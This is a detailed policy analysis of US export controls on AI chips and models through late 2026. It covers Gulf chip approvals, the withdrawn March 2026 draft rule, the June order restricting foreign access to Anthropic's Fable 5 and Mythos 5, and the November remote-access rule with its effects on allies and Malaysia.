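When Commerce approved the chips for G42 and Humain, people familiar with the approvals declined to tell Bloomberg which security conditions applied. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) listed publishing the requirements, as part of a clear roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf, as a policy consideration. The institute supports the exports because it thinks the United States needs data centers abroad to stay ahead of China in total computing power. It is therefore interested in publication partly so that other companies can prepare to meet the terms.

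BIS could presumably publish the standards for the Gulf, since in January 2025 it published 19 paragraphs of conditions without revealing any company's confidential information. Some details could reasonably stay private, because license applications contain business information and a precise description of a building's defenses could help an intruder.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge complaints by some US officials about the May agreement with the Emirates. They thought its security conditions were not detailed enough, and that the United States had not received enough, particularly on China, for raising the quota from 100,000 chips a year to 500,000. Microsoft described the safeguards on its September licenses as "updated and stringent", which suggests that the conditions became tighter during the months of negotiation, but nobody outside the process can compare the two versions.

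BIS's ability to carry out inspections is a related concern. The agency keeps export control staff in the Emirates, works with the local authorities, and says the country has become a regional leader in trade controls. But the Emirati government has a conflict of interest, because its national security adviser chairs G42, the company with the most to gain from a lenient inspection. This is less of a problem for the four fifths of the chips that go to American operators instead of G42.

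### Unequal treatment

Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* noted that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the status that the Emirates gained in July 2026. That is true of the whole package, which also covers military equipment and satellites. For chips, Israel was already better off because its companies needed no license under the rules BIS was enforcing. Nvidia announced in late November 2026 that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. Saudi Arabia has more reason to object than Israel, since Humain received the same approval as G42 in 2025 but no exemption in 2026.

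BIS justified the difference by citing the Emirates' support in the war with Iran, their export controls and their investment of over $1 trillion in the United States. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the arrangement a "gold standard" for cooperation on AI. A government that has fought alongside the United States and tightened its customs checks can fairly expect better terms than one that has not. But BIS did not rank its reasons, so a Saudi official could not tell whether better terms would require stronger customs enforcement, more military support or a larger investment.

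Poland had made the same complaint about the tiers. Negotiation gives a government someone to ask for better terms, but it suits countries that can offer a lot of money or a military base. Most of the roughly 120 countries in tier 2 had neither on the scale of the Gulf states.

### Investment as a price

The matching formula drew criticism in both countries. Emirati officials were frustrated at how slowly the United States approved chips after their government pledged $1.4 trillion. In Washington, some officials and members of Congress questioned whether such a large site should be abroad, especially in a country with close business ties to China.

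David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied to the second group that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. He said the policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", whereas the Biden administration's limits had pushed these countries toward Chinese suppliers. Huawei had tried to sell in the Emirates, offering a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, already a generation old, and remote access to better systems in China, but it had made little progress by July 2025.

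Sacks and his allies took the offer as a reason to move faster, while other officials took it as evidence that Huawei had little to sell. The second reading is more plausible, because a few thousand old chips could not have replaced 500,000 new ones a year. The United States therefore had the leverage to insist on detailed security terms before agreeing to the larger quota, but it used part of that leverage to get investment instead.

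Supporters can reply that the investment also improves security, because a country with hundreds of billions of dollars in American projects has more to lose if it lets chips reach China. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that G42 would match in the United States what it builds at home. Such assets might well make the Emirati government more careful about a large, visible diversion. They do much less to deter a reseller with forged papers or a Chinese company renting chips through an intermediary, since neither owns the investments.

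## January to July 2026: a draft rule based on order size, and an order on AI models

At the start of 2026, companies in France, Japan and Poland could all buy H100s on the same terms, without a license or a signed certification, because BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Over the next six months, the Commerce Department eased its policy on selling chips to China, drafted and then dropped a worldwide license requirement, and ordered an American company to keep foreigners from using two of its AI models.

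### Chips for China

On January 15, BIS switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed (Federal Register, 2026). These include Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory.

To get a case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

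- the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States for use there;
- chip factories will not shift capacity away from similar or better chips for American users;
- its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.

These conditions protect only American buyers. If a sale to Shanghai delayed a Japanese cloud company's order by six months, the exporter could still truthfully certify that it met them.

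The policy also applies only to exports from the United States. A Dutch distributor sending H200s from its own stock to Shanghai would still face a presumption of denial. So would a Chinese company seeking H200s for a data center in Frankfurt, although it could get a case-by-case review for one in Shanghai.

In early March, officials were discussing a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, as Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, all Polish buyers without special approval would have shared about 50,000 H100s through 2027. The comparison makes China's position look better than it was, because every sale still needed a license and security requirements were holding up shipments. But the Dutch and Japanese governments had good reason to object to the change. They had agreed with Washington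 to restrict their companies' sales of chipmaking machines to China, and had done so since 2023. Now an American company could hope to sell finished AI chips there.

### The draft of March 2026

In late February, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. The government posted only its title, "AI Action Plan Implementation", but journalists had learned its contents by March 5. Companies would have needed US government permission for almost all exports of AI chips to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

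The draft sorted buyers by the size of their order instead of by country. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the sizes in Nvidia's GB300 chips:

- Up to 1,000 chips, the buyer would get quick approval.
- Above 1,000, the buyer would need pre-authorization from the department before it could apply for a license. It would have to disclose its business activities and might have to admit American inspectors.
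- From 200,000 chips run by one company in one country, there would also have to be security assurances between governments and investment in American AI infrastructure.

By Harithas's conversion, 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s, and 200,000 equal about 760,000.

Alper and Nellis of Reuters saw a document on the draft and described stricter terms for smaller orders. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license, unless the seller monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that kept them from being linked into a cluster. A university seeking 500 GB300s to train a model could not have used that exemption, because training spreads work across many linked chips. Companies seeking up to 100,000 chips would already have needed assurances from their governments. For 200,000 or more, the document listed investment and security guarantees as alternatives.

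A French company building in France, or a Japanese company building in Japan, would have been in this position:

| Order | AI Diffusion Rule | What BIS enforced in March 2026 | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB300s | Signed certification | No license | Quick approval, or an exemption for monitored, unlinked chips |
| 5,000 GB300s | Signed certification, which the seller sent to BIS | No license | Pre-authorization, disclosure, a license, possible inspections and perhaps government assurances |
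| 200,000 GB300s | Signed certification, which the seller sent to BIS | No license | The same, plus investment in the US or security guarantees |

The order for 5,000 chips matters most, since few allied companies would order 200,000. Those 5,000 chips equal about 19,000 H100s, a normal size for a serious data center. Under the stricter account of the draft, the French company would have had to ask its government to negotiate with the US government first. In January 2025, BIS had expected such negotiations only of countries outside the 18 allies.

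Under the draft, a Polish company would have been in the same position as the French one. This would have answered Poland's complaint about being in "the second basket", but only by removing France's exemption. The reports mention no national cap, so a Polish company with a large project might still have preferred the draft to the AI Diffusion Rule, though neither company would have preferred the draft to the rules BIS was enforcing at the time.

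Tom's Hardware calculated that chips would become twice as expensive if the department applied the Emirati formula of a dollar invested in the United States for each dollar spent at home. That overstates the cost, because the buyer would own its American investment and might earn a return on it. But the buyer would still have to raise twice the capital and put half of it in a country it had not chosen. The Emirates could do this with state funds, while a French cloud company would have had to persuade its banks to lend the money.

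Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft rule could help stop chips from reaching China. But he called the license requirements too broad, and said their global reach raised concerns that the administration cared more about gaining leverage over allies than about security. The AI Diffusion Rule also required licenses worldwide, but it exempted allies. Without that exemption, the draft rule would have let the department hold up any large French or Japanese order until it got something in return, even if the order posed no risk.

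### The denial and the withdrawal

On the day of the first reports, the Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules but denied that it was returning to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it wanted to formalize the approach of its Middle East agreements.

The denial was accurate about the draft's structure, which had no country tiers and, as far as the reports show, no controls on model weights. But it was misleading about the burden, because the draft was much stricter on the 18 allies than the rule the department had just called overreaching.

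A senior White House official said the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls" and that Trump opposed any approach resembling Biden's restrictions, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026).

On March 13, the department withdrew the draft. An official told Freifeld that it "was always a draft and remains a draft". The government's website gave no reason for the withdrawal, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Freifeld's *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* reports that a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration.

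Allied governments had only eight days between the first reports of the draft rule and its withdrawal, and no published text to comment on. Some may have complained privately, but the public evidence suggests that a dispute inside Washington led to the withdrawal. If the Commerce Department had won that dispute, French and Japanese companies would have needed licenses that they had not needed even under Biden.

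### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The withdrawn draft covered only chips. In June, allied users lost access to AI models.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It offered Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against misuse, to the general public, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent the company a letter that required a license before any foreign person could use either model, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

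Like the government's October 2023 notice to Nvidia, the letter took effect immediately. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Officials acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Neither account involves misuse by anyone in an allied country. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the release, but the order made no exception for the institute.

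The legal basis was poorly suited to controls on allies. Lutnick cited both a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and an EAR provision on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

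The department eased the order for American organizations first. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of American "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). A British engineer at a listed American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a British power company could not.

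The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners, at home and abroad. So even after the license requirement ended, a European bank in the partner program depended on talks between Anthropic and American officials for access to Mythos 5.

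### The same case under the January 2025 rule

If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were above the training threshold for its control on model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated allies as follows:

| Who wanted access | AI Diffusion Rule | Order of June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German or Polish company using the model over the internet | No license | License |
| French company storing the weights in Lyon | No license if the site met the security conditions | License |
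| Polish company storing the weights in Warsaw | License, with a presumption of denial | License |
| French citizen on Anthropic's permanent staff in the US | No license | License, until the exemption of June 26 |

The last row follows from an exemption in AGORA's copy of the regulation. It let permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries work with controlled weights, whatever their nationality. BIS's exemption thus depended on where the employer was based, whereas the June order restricted access by the worker's own nationality. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that shutting out foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

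In June 2026 the control on model weights was still in the regulations, with its exemption for allies. The department could have enforced it against Anthropic, but that would have meant reviving part of a rule it had disowned. It also would not have affected people who used the models over the internet, where the alleged danger lay.

The list of allies would not have prevented the letter, however, because it exempted allied companies only from the rule's own license requirements, and BIS issued the letter under separate powers it had held throughout. If the Biden administration had wanted to cut off German users in the same way, Germany's place on the list would probably have given those users a political argument but no legal protection.

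### The European response

In early 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said only that the chip rule might affect European supercomputers. He was more direct on June 14, 2026, saying that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. He accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but called them a shared challenge. The Commission was examining the practical consequences for European users.

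In January 2025 the Commission objected that the US was dividing EU members. The June order treated them all alike, so the Commission now objected that the US was treating partners worse than Americans. In practice, ordinary American users lost Fable 5 for as long as Germans did, because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality. That gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. If companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and American customers would have no reason to complain.

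According to The Decoder, Regnier also said the episode further illustrated why Europe needs more technological sovereignty. The Commission had published a package of proposals to that end on June 3, nine days before the order. The package includes a second Chips Act and a law meant to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) puts the planned investment at €422 billion over a decade, though the Commission had not settled how to finance it.

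More data centers would help European companies run their own models, but the centers would need far more American chips. Until Europe has another chip supplier, the plan would leave it more exposed to a chip rule like the March draft, even as it reduced the risk from an order on AI models like the one in June.

Some politicians went further than the Commission. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on AI, described the order as a further step toward making such cut-offs normal.

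### Standing without a list

Allied users regained access to Fable 5 through talks between the US government and Anthropic. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to ensure alignment across the US Government" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). He did not mention any foreign government. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom belonged to the supply-chain alliance Pax Silica, but their users had still lost access.

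A formal list would have helped allies more with chips than with models. If there had been a published exemption, a French company could have cited it in March and asked why the department wanted to remove it. Because BIS relied on an enforcement policy instead, officials had no exemption to repeal and could draft a new system without explaining why France had lost its place. The lack of a list helped Poland, which now faced the same terms as France, though those terms depended just as much on decisions in Washington.

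Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that acting alone could increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. The short-term leverage is easier to see in the June episode than the move away from American AI. European politicians called for alternatives within days, but Europe's leading developer, Mistral, was still behind its American competitors, and European users had little choice but to wait.

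*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that smaller powers negotiate guarantees of access, among other measures such as keeping openly published models as a backup. A guarantee would have to limit what the Commerce Department can do by letter, which no agreement between the United States and the EU did. Even a promise of 30 days' notice would have been enough in June, since the two sides settled the dispute in less than three weeks. But Washington is unlikely to promise a month's notice for a model it believes someone could use as a weapon.

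## November 2026: formal rescission and the rule on remote access

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations and put a new interim final rule into force, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This confirmed in writing that companies in Germany and Poland could get H100s without a license. The new rule mainly covers Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries, which BIS had previously restricted only loosely. Most allied buyers still need no license, but allied data centers now have to know who their customers are and who owns those customers.

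### What BIS removed and what it kept

According to Holland & Knight, BIS deleted the worldwide license requirement, the allies' exception, the low-volume exception, the data-center VEU approvals and the control on model weights. Without the control on model weights, the Commerce Department would presumably have to send another letter to control a model like Fable 5 again.

BIS has now stated in the Federal Register that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", which would make it hard for BIS to defend a belated penalty for earlier sales to Poland. The statement is not quite accurate, because BIS said in May 2026 that it was enforcing the headquarters test through one of the rule's provisions.

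Two parts of the rule survive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026): the exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. BIS needed that reach to control how a buyer in Munich uses an H100 made in Taiwan. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the chip also stays under US rules after someone has built it into a foreign server.

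### How renting became a target

Since October 2023, Chinese companies had needed a license to buy the best chips, in China or abroad, but renting them seemed to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in neighboring countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers.

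Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk in January 2025 that Malaysia was adding around three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor BIS's May 2025 policy statement would have stopped most rentals of such capacity by Chinese companies.

### The threshold

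Under the new control, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Four of Nvidia's current GB300 racks, with 72 chips each, together exceed the threshold. WilmerHale calls it notably low. It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule let a single buyer import each year without a license.

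It is also far below what a developer needs for a frontier model. At peak speed, a cluster of that size would take more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 133 million seconds, or 1,543 days

BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent both the training and running of advanced models for military and intelligence purposes, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A low threshold also reduces the benefit of splitting a large rental among several providers. But it covers a lot of ordinary business, such as a Chinese carmaker running a voice assistant for its European customers.

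BIS made one exemption, for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese online shop could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Germany to decide which shoes to show each visitor. The exemption would no longer apply if the shop used the chips to write product descriptions, because the definition excludes systems that generate new content.

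### A German data center with a Chinese customer

Suppose that a German cloud company has 5,000 H100s in Munich and rents 600 of them to the local subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou. That is about 9.5 million TPP, so nobody needs a license. In January 2027 the customer asks for 200 more:

800 × 15,832 ≈ 12.7 million TPP

The German company now needs a license from BIS before it can agree. The chips stay in the same racks, but BIS treats a change from permitted to prohibited use as a transfer within a country. According to WilmerHale, whoever holds the chips must get the license, even if they had no part in importing them. BIS decides case by case, and no license exception applies unless stated otherwise.

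The company can't avoid the threshold by putting the extra 200 chips in Leipzig if its two sites share work, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together, including those with only digital links. But on the rule's wording, the customer could rent 600 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. This would be of limited use for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but it would work well for running a chatbot.

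Even if BIS grants the license, the Munich site will be harder to supply. The requirement applies to chips "destined to" a data center that provides more than the threshold. Read literally, it means a supplier would need a license for every new H100 going there, including those meant for a German hospital. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

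BIS now says that the 2023 headquarters test also covers data centers of any size where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. If the German company had only 500 H100s and rented 300 to the Hangzhou group, it would be far below 12 million TPP, but a supplier would still need a license for the chips.

The control covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips rented in a data center in Virginia, as the National Law Review points out. The Hangzhou company could rent 5,000 H100s there without this license, while its German provider would need one to provide 800. This advantage is limited to sites in the United States, because American cloud companies have no exemption for their data centers abroad.

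BIS's treatment of Chinese companies now depends heavily on where the chips are and who owns them. The Hangzhou company can get a case-by-case review to rent more than the threshold in Frankfurt. If it wants to own H200s there, it still faces a presumption of denial, which BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) left in place. The difference makes sense for security because a German operator can cut off a customer.

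### Checking the customer's customers

A supplier who did not know about the Chinese customer has not violated the new control. But BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and it expects suppliers to obtain details of how a data center checks its own customers. Those checks must cover who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

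According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts computing power used by a customer from another country if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A French start-up that rented 1,000 H100s in Munich and supplied its model to a Shanghai bank could therefore put its German provider over the threshold. To find out, the provider would have to ask the start-up about its clients, and the chip supplier would have to ask the provider.

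Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that when no license is needed, the supplier must warn the recipient that serving such customers above the threshold later would require one, which the recipient would have to apply for. For most German and Polish data centers, this notice and a questionnaire about customers are the rule's main visible effects. They are much less burdensome than Supplement No. 10's requirements for windowless server rooms and American auditors. But the supplement applied mainly to companies that wanted special approval or controlled model weights, whereas any data center that buys advanced chips will face the new questions.

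### Ninety days for existing services

Data centers that already provided more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 lists as an open question what happens to a data center that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline. This could happen to a German operator, because BIS has not committed to deciding within the 90 days.

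BIS also had not identified which prohibition such a license would lift, according to WilmerHale. If the Hangzhou company has rented the same 800 chips since 2025, the use has not changed, so there has been no new transfer for BIS to license. This may be why BIS threatened to restrict the operator's future purchases rather than to penalize it for continuing the service.

### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

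The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS said these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to Legal 500, exports to about 45 countries now need licenses, up from roughly 40.

The requirement has no national cap, but it now affects small orders too because the low-volume exception is gone. A Malaysian university that wants 16 H100s now generally needs a license. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it could have imported 1,700 a year without one. Saudi buyers, who had not known whether they could rely on the exception for small orders, now know they cannot.

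BIS reviews applications case by case. It considers the effect on US security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. A government can improve its controls and its cooperation, so Malaysia can do more to improve its position than Poland could in 2025, when one of the criteria was the kind of AI industry a country had.

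Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports listing the parties, their parents, the product, the quantity and the destination. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a license, while a German competitor has to apply for one. The AI Diffusion Rule treated the two more equally, since both could have sought universal VEU approval. If BIS is worried about smuggling out of Malaysia, it is hard to see why a German bank's data center there is a greater risk than an American bank's. BIS could have asked the German bank's suppliers for the same monthly reports.

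The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes. BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system, and it did not exempt allies.

### The Emirates

Buyers in the United Arab Emirates also need licenses, but their applications carry a presumption of approval. The buyers BIS exempted in July 2026 remain exempt. Holland & Knight describes the Emirati license requirement as new, while Legal 500 says the rule preserves the July terms. Both descriptions are reasonable because the commercial terms are much the same but now have a firmer legal basis.

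The exemption does not override the new control on data centers. G42 can buy H100s without a license, but like the company in Munich, it needs one to rent more than 757 of them to Chinese companies.

### Chip designers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries differently when a company designs its own chips and has them made abroad. If the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country where AI chips need a license, the Remote Access Rule leaves chip factories fewer ways to overcome the presumptions BIS set in its January 2025 companion rule.

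It also requires a license before a factory or packaging company can send a finished AI chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". BIS approves designers individually. Authorized status is open only to designers headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which cover most of America's close partners, including Poland. Israel is in neither group. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers without individual approval therefore face immediate disruption.

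If an Israeli start-up designs an AI chip and a factory in Taiwan makes it, the factory now needs an American license to send the finished chips to Tel Aviv. The start-up's neighbor can import Nvidia chips without one. This is odd if the aim is to prevent diversion, since the neighbor could resell its chips just as easily. BIS may have worried that Chinese companies would use designers in third countries as fronts, but that would call for checking a designer's owners and customers, and an Israeli designer can pass such a check only by seeking approval.

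In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had extended the deadline for approval applications to December 31, 2026. That left designers about six weeks to apply after the new rule took effect.

### Sorting by diversion risk instead of alliance

The table compares the two rules for an order of 5,000 H100s, and for a rental of 800.

| Transaction | AI Diffusion Rule | Remote Access Rule |
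|---|---|---|
| German company, data center in Germany | Signed certification | No license, but customer checks |
| Polish company, data center in Poland | License above the low-volume limit, counted against Poland's cap | No license, but customer checks |
| Malaysian company, data center in Malaysia | License above the low-volume limit, counted against Malaysia's cap | License for any quantity, no cap |
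| American company, data center in Malaysia | Universal VEU approval or license | No license, but monthly reports |
| German company, data center in Malaysia | Universal VEU approval or license | License |
| German data center renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company | No license unless for training a controlled model | License |

The new rule answers Poland's objection better than any earlier one. In 2025 BIS capped about 120 countries without explaining why it chose each one. Now it has named five, and it has evidence for at least Malaysia and Singapore, including the import figures and the alleged $390 million server scheme in Singapore. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. The public case against Brazil is weaker. Patel had mentioned it to ChinaTalk as one of the places where the United States had little control over new data centers, but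 that does not show that chips were smuggled there.

Diversion risk explains only part of the arrangement, though. The Emirates came under licensing in 2023 because of the same concern about chips reaching China, but have since negotiated a presumption of approval. American companies are exempt in all five countries, whatever their record. A government that wants to improve its position would have to consider its customs checks, its relations with Washington and the nationality of the companies building its data centers.

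### BIS's authority over rented computing power

The new control narrows BIS's long-standing advice that providing computing power is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) expected the bill to affect cloud providers and data center operators as well as chipmakers. BIS had supported the bill, but it had not become law when BIS imposed controls on the same companies by regulation. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority to impose all of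 those controls.

BIS tried to avoid the problem by regulating the chips instead of the service. The 2018 Act lets it control exports, reexports and transfers, and BIS has long restricted shipments according to what the buyer will do with the goods. This gives BIS a strong basis for requiring a license when a supplier ships new H100s to Munich knowing that they will serve a Chinese company. The basis is weaker when the German operator already owns the chips and only signs a new rental contract, because BIS has to call that contract a transfer even though the chips' owner and location have not changed. The 90-day requirement has the weakest basis, because there may be no transfer at all when the service has not changed.

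BIS's claim about the past is also open to dispute. BIS says the 2023 test "is not, and has never been limited" to chips that go to Chinese companies, and it tells companies that violated its reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centers significant but contestable. The text of the 2023 test gives BIS an argument, since it covers chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and someone can buy chips for a company without sending them to it. But BIS's policy statement of May 2025 is hard to reconcile with this reading. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the statement treated the supply of chips for Chinese training as a warning sign. If a license had already been necessary wherever a Chinese company was the main user, BIS would have had good reason to say so then.

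A German company that relied on BIS's published advice when it opened a data center in 2024 with a Chinese main customer must now decide whether to report its supplier's delivery as a possible violation of US law.

### A rule written outside BIS

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the president's security staff) wrote the rule and told the bureau to issue it. Under an executive order, "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

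*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. That seems likely, because an agency that supported a rule would have little reason to announce that others had written it. Such a disagreement might also explain some unresolved issues, such as the 90-day license with no clear prohibition behind it, though BIS also left many issues unresolved in rules it wrote itself.

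The rule's authorship makes it harder for allied governments and companies to know whom to persuade. They can send comments to BIS until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the threshold and the linking of data centers. But BIS may not be free to change what the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, and neither of them normally handles export licenses.

### Malaysia's response

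Malaysia had the most to lose in Southeast Asia. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment it approved.

Malaysia's government quickly decided to comply. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that he was seeking clarification from Washington and would notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). A week later, second finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said "We will comply" and that he expected the two countries to find common ground.

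Amir also played down the harm, pointing out that mostly Western companies run Malaysia's largest data centers. He had a point, since the American ones are exempt from the new license requirement. The bank CIMB estimated that in the worst case, with six months of disruption and a quarter of ongoing construction postponed, economic growth would be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is small for an economy growing at around 5%, but the harm would not be small for a local company whose data center depends on Chinese customers.

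Malaysia's larger difficulty is a lack of information. Johari's ministry did not have details of operators' Chinese customers because operators had never had to disclose them. An analyst at MBSB Research said that most operators had confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that companies renting out only buildings and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that Malaysia plans to make data centers declare the US-controlled chips they hold. But the government does not expect to present its data center bill to parliament until 2027, and the American deadline for existing services is in mid-February.

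On December 1, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He said his officials were struggling to enforce the rules without customer records. BIS will soon have much of this information, because license applications will identify most new buyers in Malaysia and the monthly reports will cover the American ones. BIS has good reason to share the names, since it has said it will judge Malaysia partly on its enforcement of export controls.
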